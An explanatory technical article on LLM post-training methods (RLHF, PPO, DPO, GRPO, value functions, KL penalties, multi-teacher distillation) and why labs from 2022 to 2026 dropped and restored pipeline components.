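# Why alignment labs keep reintroducing components that simplified methods removed

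## The full training pipeline and what each part does

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text, and is meant to make the model useful, safe and capable at tasks. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses and an optimizer adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. RLHF has many parts, and since 2022 researchers have repeatedly proposed recipes with fewer. For instance, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces a learned value function with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. Each recipe rests on a simplicity claim, that a component can be removed without hurting performance. Some of the removed components later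 came back, often in altered form, but others did not.

The usual reference case for the full method is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its three training steps. First, the model learns to imitate answers written by people. Then a second model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its answers score well with the second. OpenAI trained three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Human raters preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

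Training recipes have grown since then, though their building blocks are still largely those of InstructGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), an online textbook that is still being updated, now covers 2026 recipes in which a lab trains around ten specialist models and merges their skills into one.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A model trained only to predict text continues a document rather than answering a question. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, which completed the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name and then ran on into unrelated governors, executive orders and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, replied to the same prompt with two sentences about George W. Bush.

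Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the first part of this change. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote example responses, and the training set held about 13,000 prompts. Training raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the example, given everything before it. Ouyang and colleagues made sixteen passes over the data, although the model's error on held-out examples began to rise after one. The extra passes still improved human ratings, which suggests that how closely a model matches the example text is a poor measure of how much people like its answers.

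Besides improving the model, SFT produces the starting point for reinforcement learning, the source of most of the responses that people later compare, and the fixed reference from which the later stage measures drift. But imitation only shows the model one acceptable response, token by token, and not which responses to avoid. The later stages rate whole responses and can make bad ones less likely. They made a large difference for InstructGPT, which raters preferred to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73 percent of the time.

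### Human comparisons and the reward model

People find it easier to rank answers than to write perfect ones or to give consistent marks out of ten. InstructGPT's labelers therefore ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Every pair of responses in a ranking gives one comparison, so each prompt produced between six and 36 comparisons.

A reward model turns these comparisons into a score for any response, including responses that nobody has rated. It is a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

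P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here r is the score. Equal scores imply an even chance. A gap of one point implies that people choose the higher-scored response 73 percent of the time, and a gap of two points implies 88 percent. The gap is thus the logarithm of the odds. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made:

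loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues chose the constant so that the labelers' demonstrations had an average score of zero. When they shuffled all pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each response appeared in several pairs. They solved this by treating all pairs from one prompt as a single training example.

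The resulting score is a rough proxy for human judgment. Labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. When the team trained reward models on some groups of labelers, the models predicted those groups' choices with 72 percent accuracy and an unseen group's choices with 70 percent. Optimizing for high scores will therefore also favor responses that the reward model overrates.

### Reward minus distance

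In the third stage the model being trained takes the name *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each next token. The policy writes a complete response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. Such a sampled response is a *rollout*. This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. Its core objective is:

maximize: expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a statistical distance between two probability distributions. One estimates it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the policy's probability for each response divided by the reference model's. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference. Lambert explains that a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting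 point and gives the optimizer less freedom to increase reward.

InstructGPT used β = 0.02. If a response has 200 tokens and the policy makes each of them 28 percent more likely than the reference does, each token adds about 0.25 (the logarithm of 1.28) to the log ratio. The whole response then has a log ratio of about 50 and a penalty of 0.02 × 50 = 1.0. That cancels one point of reward, the gap at which the reward model predicts a 73-to-27 preference. Small shifts per token carry a small penalty, but a response that the reference model would almost never produce needs a much higher score to offset its penalty.

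InstructGPT used a KL penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model, but the penalty did not preserve everything the original model could do. When the team applied reinforcement learning to the 175-billion-parameter model, its score for translation from French fell from 38.9 to 24.2 on the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with human translations. Adding a term to the objective that kept training the policy on ordinary pretraining text brought the score back up to 34.3. A stronger KL penalty could not replace this term, although both seem to keep the policy close to the original model. In a separate test on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised β, the penalty's coefficient, to as much as a hundred times its usual value. This did not repair the declines on standard benchmarks, and it cut the reward sharply.

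### The policy gradient and the baseline

The optimizer cannot differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's parameters directly, because sampling a token is a random choice. Policy-gradient methods get round this by sampling responses and then making each sampled token more or less likely according to how well things turned out:

g = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, aₜ is the next token, and π is the policy. The gradient ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely. The *advantage*, Aₜ, sets the size and sign of the step in that direction. E is an average over many rollouts.

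In the simplest version, Aₜ is just the reward of the response. This gives the right direction on average, but each estimate is very noisy. Subtracting a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected reward, reduces the noise. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses with equal probability, where response A earns 10.2 and response B earns 9.8, and a single parameter, the log odds of A, controls the choice. With raw rewards, a sample of A gives a gradient of +5.1 and a sample of B gives −4.9. The average is +0.1, which slightly favors A, but each single sample gives a gradient about 50 times larger, in a direction that depends on which response was drawn. With a baseline of 10, both samples give +0.1, so the average is unchanged and, in this example, there is no noise left.

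Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one. If every token had the same advantage b, the expected gradient would be b times the gradient of that sum, which is zero since the sum is constant. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proved the general result that the baseline may depend on the prompt and all earlier tokens, but not on the token being evaluated.

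This result matters for any argument about removing a baseline estimator. A bad baseline of this kind makes gradients noisier, so training needs more rollouts, but it does not by itself direct training toward the wrong target. A batch average, a moving average and a large neural network can each serve as the baseline, but they leave different amounts of noise in the gradients.

### How PPO clips updates

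Generating rollouts is slow, so it helps to take several optimization steps on each batch. After the first step, the current policy differs from the one that generated the batch. Weighting each token by ρ, the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it, can correct for this difference. With no limit on ρ, repeated steps on the same batch can change the policy enough to damage it.

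Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the limit that early RLHF adopted. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) maximizes, for each token:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and InstructGPT used ε = 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 at sampling time and a positive advantage. Training raises its probability up to 0.12, above which the objective is flat and the token adds nothing to the gradient. If the advantage is negative, the cutoff is 0.08. The limit is one-sided because the formula takes a minimum. If other tokens' updates have moved the probability the wrong way, the gradient that would bring it back stays active.

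PPO was itself a simplification of trust region policy optimization, which explicitly constrained the size of each update and needed compute-intensive second-order calculations to do so. The evidence for PPO's clip came from seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without any limit on updates, the average score was −0.39, largely because of a very poor result on one task. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best setting of a KL penalty on each update averaged 0.74.

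Those were tiny networks learning from scratch, and a large language model has a much better starting point. Lambert points out that language-model training often takes only one gradient step per batch. The ratio is then exactly 1 when the step is computed, so the clip has no effect and the KL penalty to the reference model restrains the policy instead. InstructGPT split each batch of 512 rollouts into eight steps, so its clip could take effect. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes training without the clip.

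The clip and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both compare the policy with an earlier version of itself. The clip uses the version from the start of the current batch, so it requires only a stored list of token probabilities. The KL penalty requires the reference model, because it compares the policy with the version from the start of the whole stage.

### The value function and generalized advantage estimation

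PPO usually takes its baseline from a *value function*, or critic, a learned model that predicts from a partial response the reward the finished response will get. The reward model scores only the finished response, whereas the value function makes a new prediction after every token. The value function must keep learning as the policy changes, because its predictions depend on how the current policy tends to finish a partial response. Training fits these predictions to the rewards that rollouts receive, minus the KL penalty.

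A running forecast makes it possible to credit individual tokens. If the forecast rises when a token appears, that token probably helped. The change in forecast, plus any reward received at that step, is the *temporal-difference residual*:

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V is the value function's prediction, and it counts as zero once the response has ended. One could use δₜ alone as the advantage. The estimate would have little noise, but it would rest on the value function's next prediction in place of the observed final reward. This substitution is *bootstrapping*, and if the predictions are wrong, the gradient is biased. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) blends in later residuals with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

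Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

(The general formula also contains a discount factor that shrinks distant rewards. InstructGPT, like most RLHF, did not discount.)

In this example, a three-token response receives a final reward of 1 with no KL penalty. The value function predicts 0.5 from the prompt alone, 0.7 after the first token and 0.4 after the second. The three residuals are +0.2, −0.3 and +0.6. The table gives each token's advantage for three settings of λ.

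| Token | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.20 | +0.46 | +0.50 |
| Second | −0.30 | +0.27 | +0.30 |
| Third | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

The second token gets a negative advantage at λ = 0, because the prediction fell when it appeared, and a positive one at λ = 1, because the response ended well. The λ = 1 column is the final reward minus the prediction made just before each token (1 − 0.5, 1 − 0.7 and 1 − 0.4). Every later prediction cancels because it appears in the sum of residuals once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. No bootstrapping remains, and the value function serves only as a baseline, so its errors can add noise but not bias, by the argument about baselines.

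Choosing λ therefore means deciding how far to trust the value function. Schulman and colleagues considered bias worse than noise, since more data reduces noise but not bias. In their experiments with simulated walking robots, values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, and λ = 0 performed poorly. On one task, standing up from the floor, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models.

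That default may not suit language models. The robots received a reward at every step, a hundredth of a second apart, while a language model typically gets one score at the end of its response. At λ = 0.95, the final reward reaches a token 100 places earlier with a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Early in a long response, nearly all the learning signal therefore comes from the value function's predictions.

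### Four models in memory

One round of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning ran as follows:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. The reference model computes its own probability for every token, which gives the KL penalty.
4. The value function predicts the eventual reward at every token, and GAE turns rewards and predictions into advantages.
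5. The optimizer updates the policy with the clipped objective and the value function with a squared-error loss.

This stage requires four large models. Training updates the policy and the value function, while the reference model and the reward model stay frozen.

A frozen model needs memory only for its weights, which take two bytes per parameter at 16-bit precision. A model in training needs roughly sixteen bytes per parameter, because the machine must also hold gradients, a full-precision copy of the weights and two running averages for the optimizer. Four models of 7 billion parameters each, two frozen and two in training, therefore need about 252 gigabytes before any working memory. The value function takes 112 of those gigabytes and the reference model takes 14.

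The models can differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 6-billion-parameter value function with every policy, and started the value function from the reward model's weights. They had considered 175-billion-parameter versions, but training those was less stable and would have required much more computation. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward models led to equally strong policies. By the same byte count, the value function took about 3 percent of the memory when paired with the largest policy and over 70 percent when paired with the smallest, so how much memory a lab saves by removing it depends heavily on the sizes of the models.

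| Component | Job | Cost | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teaches the model to answer and gives reinforcement learning a starting point | Example responses and a training stage | Few early rollouts are good enough to reinforce |
| Human comparisons | Record which responses people prefer | Labelers' time, for every new domain | Errors in the substitute signal pass into the policy |
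| Reward model | Scores responses that nobody has rated | A training stage and a frozen model in memory | Learning stays tied to responses people have already compared |
| Reference model and KL penalty | Limit drift from the starting policy | A frozen model, an extra pass over each rollout, and β to tune | The policy exploits errors in the reward model |
| Pretraining text in the objective | Preserves older abilities | In InstructGPT, eight text samples per rollout | Scores fall on tasks such as translation |
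| Baseline | Reduces noise in the gradient | Almost nothing if it is an average | Training needs many more rollouts |
| Value function | Supplies a baseline for each token and makes bootstrapping possible | A second model in training | Every token in a response gets the same credit |
| GAE with λ below 1 | Filters out noise from later tokens | Little computation, but bias if the value function is wrong | Advantages for early tokens are noisier |
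| PPO clipping | Limits change within one batch | Almost nothing, plus ε to tune | Repeated steps on old data can wreck the policy |

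## What labs removed and restored, 2022 to 2026

Meta, DeepSeek and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) have each published several generations of post-training recipes. Comparing each recipe with the lab's previous one shows which parts of the InstructGPT pipeline the lab dropped and which it later restored. But labs also change the base model, the data and the hardware between generations. A part's return therefore indicates that the lab thought it was worth the resources, but usually doesn't show how much it improved the final model.

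### Meta: Llama 2 to Llama 4

Meta trained Llama 2, released in July 2023, with two reward models, where InstructGPT had used one. *Llama 2* (2023) suggests that helpfulness and safety can conflict, which may make it hard for a single reward model to judge both well. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model predicted people's choices 63.2 percent of the time and the safety model 56.2 percent. On the safety comparisons, the safety model led narrowly, 64.5 percent to 62.8 percent. During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score for prompts it had tagged as risky and for any response that scored below 0.15 on safety, and the helpfulness score for everything else.

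Meta started with a simpler optimization method than InstructGPT's. It trained five successive versions of the model, using only *rejection sampling* through the fourth. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the model learns to imitate it, as in supervised fine-tuning. This requires no value function or policy gradient. After the fourth version, Meta added PPO on top of rejection sampling, with a KL penalty as in InstructGPT. This restored online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from responses it has just written, within the same project. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, each PPO iteration took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 iterations took about 18 to 37 hours.

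Meta also reversed a smaller simplification. Through the third version, it chose training examples only from the previous version's samples. The third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines, so Meta brought back the best samples from all earlier versions. It reported a considerable improvement but gave no figures.

A year later, Meta dropped online reinforcement learning again. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a "relatively simple" procedure of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO. It says Meta chose this procedure because more complex reinforcement learning algorithms "tend to be less stable and harder to scale". Meta repeated the procedure for six rounds (Lambert and Timbers, *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, 2026), using the best models from each round to produce the samples for the next.

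DPO doesn't need a reward model to update the policy, but Meta kept one to select data. The reward model picked the best of several responses during rejection sampling and helped filter the training set. Meta counted an example as high quality if its reward was in the top quarter or if an earlier Llama 3 model gave it the highest grade. The two signals often disagreed, and using both found more of the good examples than using either alone.

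Mathematics and code needed further machinery:

- For mathematics, Meta trained stepwise reward models, which score a solution one step at a time, and used them to discard solutions with wrong intermediate steps. On harder problems these models guided a tree search for valid solutions. Scoring an unfinished solution is close to what a value function does, although here it happened while Meta prepared the data.
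- For code, training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own output did not help and could even make it worse. Meta then ran the generated programs, returned the error messages to the model and kept only the dialogues that passed every check. About 20 percent of the solutions were wrong at first but right after correction. This process produced around a million training dialogues.

Llama 3 had a simpler optimizer than Llama 2 but elaborate data preparation. The newsletter Interconnects quoted a member of its post-training team as saying that the loop had performed best empirically and also let many groups work separately and feed their data into the same process. Other labs chose differently that year. According to the same newsletter, Apple combined rejection sampling with an online algorithm that uses a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each response with the average of the others.

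Meta brought back online reinforcement learning with Llama 4 in April 2025. *The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025) describes the new order as light supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta had found that the supervised stage and DPO could restrict exploration during reinforcement learning and reduce accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. It therefore used a Llama model to identify easy supervised examples and removed them, which cut more than half of the supervised data. For Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters, it removed 95 percent. Meta kept DPO in a smaller role, to correct remaining problems with response quality.

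Meta reported a "step change in performance" from the reinforcement learning stage and its harder prompts. However, Llama 4 also had a new architecture and new pretraining data, and the announcement contains no controlled comparison with the Llama 3 recipe. Meta had also changed how it ran online training. Its older software kept all the models used in reinforcement learning together in memory, while new software for Behemoth put them on separate groups of processors. Meta credits this change with a roughly tenfold gain in training efficiency.

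Llama 4 is evidence for the return of online reinforcement learning, but not of PPO and its value function, because Meta named no algorithm. Meta filtered out prompts with zero advantage, which fits a group method such as GRPO better than PPO. Under GRPO, every response has zero advantage when all responses to a prompt earn the same reward.

### DeepSeek: V3 to V4

DeepSeek replaced the value function with group averages and has not restored it. Lambert and Timbers trace the lineage from V3, released in December 2024, which used supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. An experiment called R1-Zero left out the supervised stage, and R1 restored it a month after V3. For V3.2, in December 2025, DeepSeek first trained six specialist models with reinforcement learning. It then used their responses as supervised examples for one general model and finished with a single round of GRPO on mixed tasks.

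V4 followed in April 2026, and its larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each specialist still went through supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, with settings close to those of earlier models. DeepSeek replaced the mixed round of reinforcement learning with a form of distillation that merged the specialists, even though in V3.2 that round had closed a small remaining gap between the general model and the specialists.

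DeepSeek used automatic checks for tasks with easily verified answers. For other tasks, V4 replaced the conventional reward model, trained on human comparisons, with a generative one that assesses a response against a written rubric before scoring it. The policy itself does this grading, and reinforcement learning improves both its responses and its grading. V4 therefore keeps a learned grader but removes the separate network and most of the human annotation.

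### Ai2: Tülu 2 to Olmo 3

Ai2 added a stage to its training sequence but kept DPO, the simplified part. Tülu 2, from November 2023, used supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. A year later, Tülu 3 kept both and added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Ai2 coined that name for training on automatic checks. Olmo 3, in December 2025, applied the same three stages to reasoning models, as Lambert and Timbers describe.

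Ai2 restored online reinforcement learning but kept DPO, which researchers had introduced as a replacement for it. The reward now came from automatic checks, such as whether an answer matched the correct one, instead of a learned reward model like InstructGPT's. Llama 4 also combined DPO with online reinforcement learning, but in the opposite order.

### Merging many teachers into one model

The stage that DeepSeek added in V4 has no counterpart in InstructGPT. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a lab first trains a specialist for each domain, such as mathematics or coding. A general model, the student, then writes its own responses to prompts from all the domains. At each token, the relevant specialist supplies its probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the objective as a weighted sum over more than ten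 teachers:

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

This is the same statistical distance used in the KL penalty, but here it pulls the student toward a teacher that is better at the task. The student also gets feedback on every token, as it would from a value function, although the teachers don't predict reward.

Estimating the KL divergence from only the token the student wrote takes less compute than calculating it in full, but a single estimate can be far off. Suppose the student gives two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is then 0.51. The single-token method uses the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's as the advantage, which is +0.59 for the first token and −1.61 for the second. These average to −0.51, the divergence with its sign reversed, but neither value is close to that average.

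Earlier work usually estimated the divergence without computing it over the whole vocabulary. DeepSeek found that the noise in this estimate often made training unstable, so it went back to the full computation, which covers more than 100,000 tokens. Storing that many probabilities for every token in the training text and every teacher would take too much space, so DeepSeek saved the output of each teacher's last internal layer and recomputed the probabilities when needed.

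Lambert and Timbers date the method to MiMo Flash V2, which Xiaomi released in January 2026 and trained with about six teachers. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra used two rounds of the method with more than ten teachers. Lambert and Timbers attribute its spread partly to conflicts between skills, since mixing mathematics, coding and agent tasks in one reinforcement learning run eventually improves one at the expense of another. The method also suits large organizations because separate teams can train specialists in parallel.

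Not every lab uses this method. Moonshot AI's description of Kimi K2.5 does not mention it. Microsoft merged three specialists into MAI-Thinking-1 by supervised training on their responses, then applied more reinforcement learning. *GLM-5* (2026) describes how Z.ai trained the model with reasoning, agentic and general reinforcement learning in sequence, using distillation across the stages to prevent forgetting. Z.ai then changed its reinforcement learning algorithm for GLM-5.2.

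Multi-teacher distillation was not a restored component, because no earlier lab had removed it. Its addition shows that a recipe can become more complex without restoring old parts. V4 has no value function or conventional reward model, yet it requires more than ten complete training runs before the final stage can begin.

### Parts that stayed out

DeepSeek abandoned the value function and has kept it out from V3 to V4, while rebuilding much of the rest of its recipe. If large-scale training always required a value function, DeepSeek should have run into problems without one by now.

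Labs have also largely stopped using human-written example responses. Models generated most of the training data for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that human annotations made up only 2.4 percent of the model's supervised data for languages other than English, even though good text is scarcer in those languages. Labs kept using human comparisons of responses for longer. Interconnects estimated, partly from rumors, that Meta spent at least $10 million to $20 million on them for Llama 3. Anthropic had already replaced some human comparisons with AI judgments in 2022, using a method called Constitutional AI. V4 needed only a small set of human annotations.

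InstructGPT's term for ordinary pretraining text was also dropped. Llama 2's PPO objective contains only the reward and the KL penalty. The term had addressed the loss of older abilities, and that problem returned, as the trouble with rhymes showed. Meta dealt with it by reusing old samples, and Z.ai used distillation for the same purpose. These methods count as a return of the term only if one tracks its function rather than the term itself.

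### What closed labs do not disclose

This record comes mostly from labs that release their models' weights. Meta has partly left that group with Muse Spark, a closed model released in April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports smooth gains from large-scale reinforcement learning and describes a reward for correctness with a penalty on thinking time. It does not name the algorithm or state whether training used a value function or a learned reward model. DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed.

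OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish full training recipes for their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them kept a value function throughout or dropped it and never went back. The public record therefore cannot establish what the strongest models require.

### Ledger of removals and returns

The second and third columns cover Meta, DeepSeek and Ai2, and the methods they drew on. The last column also draws on the wider set of 2026 recipes in Lambert and Timbers' survey.

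| Component | What removed it | Where it returned, and in what form | 2026 recipes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reinforcement learning | Rejection sampling in early Llama 2 versions (2023); DPO in Tülu 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024) | PPO in late Llama 2 (2023); training on automatic checks in Tülu 3 (2024); an unnamed algorithm in Llama 4 (2025) | None in the survey, though DeepSeek-V4 uses it only for specialists |
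| Value function | Rejection sampling in early Llama 2 versions (2023); GRPO (2024) | Late Llama 2 (2023), assuming the usual form of PPO; no return at DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 |
| Separate reward model | DPO (2023); automatic checks in R1-Zero (2025) | A data filter in Llama 3 (2024); a generative reward model in DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) and V4 (2026) | DeepSeek-V4, where the policy does the grading |
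| Supervised stage before reinforcement learning | R1-Zero (2025) | A first stage in R1 (2025) | MAI-Thinking-1, whose listed stages start with reinforcement learning |
| Human labels | Constitutional AI, for some comparisons (2022); model-written examples, for most of Llama 3's data (2024) | No return of human-written examples on a large scale; comparisons stayed in Llama 3 | None completely, but DeepSeek-V4 needs few |
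| KL penalty to a reference model | Rejection sampling in early Llama 2 versions (2023); DeepSeek-V3.2, for some domains such as mathematics (2025) | PPO in late Llama 2 (2023) | Unclear; DeepSeek-V4 still has reference models |
| Pretraining text in the objective | Llama 2 (2023) | No return; reused samples took over part of the job in Llama 2 | DeepSeek-V4, in its merging stage |
| Final reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | Multi-teacher distillation (2026) | No return so far | MiMo Flash V2, DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra |

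## Five explanations for the pattern

Researchers disagree about why labs restored some of the removed parts and not others. They have recently argued mostly about the value function, but each of the five explanations below also has consequences for reward models, reference models and the supervised stage.

### Changed conditions

The claim that a method works without a given component can hold for the tasks researchers tested but fail when the tasks change. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. They argue that neither PPO nor GRPO is better in general, and that the choice depends on batch size (how many rollouts go into each update), how heavily PPO bootstraps, and task complexity.

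Their reasoning starts from the expected squared error of an estimated gradient, where B is the batch size:

error = bias² + variance / B

A value function lowers the variance, but bootstrapping from its imperfect predictions adds bias, and a larger batch reduces only the variance. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a bootstrapped value function has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 100 per rollout, while group averages have no bias and a variance of 400 per rollout. The value function has the lower mean squared error with 100 rollouts per update (2 versus 4), but group averages have the lower error with 1,000 (0.4 versus 1.1). The errors are equal at 300 rollouts.

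If a longer task makes both variances four times as large, the break-even point moves to 1,200 rollouts. A lab that used 1,000 rollouts throughout would then have been right to drop the value function on the shorter task and restore it on the longer one. Without bootstrapping, there is no bias and therefore no break-even point, and the value function's lead only shrinks as batches grow. Wei and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the variance grows at most in proportion to the number of actions when the total reward stays between 0 and 1. In their training runs, GRPO generally needed larger batches to catch up on longer tasks.

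Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument informally in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong and can learn from it without finishing the game. Without a value function, a model that takes thousands of steps to reach a solution learns nothing until someone grades the solution. Sutskever expects value functions to return, but thinks that anything possible with one is possible without one, "just more slowly". On this account, a value function saves compute, and a lab with enough compute could do without it indefinitely.

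Other researchers report a similar split. *Learning Without Critics?* found value functions essential in classical control tasks, except short ones such as balancing a pole on a cart. *Li²SAO* (2026) found that group averages performed better on single-turn reasoning, while a value function performed better on agent tasks, which take many turns.

The argument also applies to other parts of the pipeline, such as the KL penalty. This penalty stops the policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward model, so it is less necessary when an automatic check supplies the reward. If changed conditions explain the pattern, a part should return first on the tasks where its absence hurts most, while recipes for other tasks continue to omit it.

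### Relocated function

After a lab removes a component, the policy, the sampling procedure or the data may serve the same purpose. The simplest example is the reward model. Lambert points out that it is optional when training on verifiable rewards, because a function that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise can score the answers.

In DPO the policy takes over. If a policy is the best possible one for the objective of reward minus distance, then its probabilities reveal the reward that it maximizes:

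reward = β × log( policy's probability / reference model's probability ) + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. DPO therefore puts this log ratio where the reward model's score would go in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the policy also serves as a reward model. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log ratio of the preferred response to +5 and lowered that of the rejected one to −5. The gap in implied reward is then 0.1 × 10 = 1 point, which corresponds to a 73 percent chance that people choose the preferred response.

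The group average in GRPO-like methods can be read as a crude value function. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), a paper from Mistral, describes the leave-one-out version as a value function that needs no training and uses only the rewards of the other responses. If four responses receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, each correct response has a baseline of 1/3 and each wrong one a baseline of 2/3. On average, this baseline equals what a perfect value function would predict from the prompt alone. It is crude because it stays the same at every token of a response.

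Sampling can recover some credit for individual steps, according to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025). Suppose three of six responses are correct, so the average reward is 0.5. Three of the six begin with the same step, and two of those three are correct. The tokens in the shared step then receive advantages of +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, which add up to +0.5. That is three times the gap between the average reward after that step (2/3) and the group average (1/2). GRPO has compared the step with the alternatives without a model trained to do so. Such overlaps were very common in practice. But once a response diverges from the others, all its later tokens get the same credit.

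*VIMPO* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends DPO's idea to the value function. It shows that for an optimal policy, the temporal-difference residual equals β times a token's log ratio minus β times the KL divergence at that point. A lab could therefore compute the change in forecast from the policy and the reference model, without a separate value function. VIMPO trains the policy to make its log ratios consistent with the rewards it receives.

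These substitutes have their own requirements, since DPO's implied reward needs a reference model and the group average needs several responses to each prompt. If a substitute has taken over the removed component's function, removing the substitute too should bring the old problem back. Without such a test, this explanation is too easy to apply, because a working system nearly always contains something that resembles the missing part.

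### Weak evidence

A less charitable explanation is that some of these parts were always useful, and the experiments suggesting otherwise were poor. Researchers who propose a method spend months making it work, and they may compare it with an older method run on its default settings. The difference in performance then reflects unequal tuning as well as the removal of the part.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) raised this suspicion early. Methods without a reward model led the academic benchmarks, yet ChatGPT and Claude relied on reward models and PPO-style training. Once Xu and colleagues had worked out which settings mattered for PPO, it beat the alternatives in all their tests.

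Papers from 2026 make a similar case for the value function. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trace its instability to common choices, such as letting it predict rewards outside the possible range. *EasyPPO* (2026) attributes the instability to noisy training targets and the handling of responses that exceed the length limit. If a few fixes to these problems make training stable, the instability came from the usual recipe and was a poor reason to drop the value function.

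Small-scale tests can also mislead. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that SimPO, a variant of DPO, ranked last among the methods it tested on models with 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. The researcher Ross Taylor told Interconnects that most open research on reasoning since DeepSeek's R1 was unhelpful because the researchers lacked the compute to see what matters. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that researchers had tested those three algorithms on different models and datasets, which makes the published results hard to compare.

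Two further claims concern evidence that outsiders rarely see. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes the published record as "the small fraction of runs that worked". The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that labs' internal versions of PPO differ materially from the public version that researchers often compare with GRPO. Nobody outside the labs can check this, but if it is true, the best-known comparisons provide little evidence of what those labs gain from a value function.

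The same criticism applies to papers that restore a component. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a large lead over standard GRPO for a method with a value function, but it also reports that most of the lead on mathematics disappeared when GRPO used the same clipping rule.

### Cost and incentives

Labs may also remove and restore parts for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of the final model. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando Ceron and colleagues) calls the move away from value functions "largely pragmatic", because value functions take a lot of compute to train at this scale and often fail when a long response receives only a single reward. Venkatraman and colleagues add that the engineering was hard to justify while simpler methods worked well.

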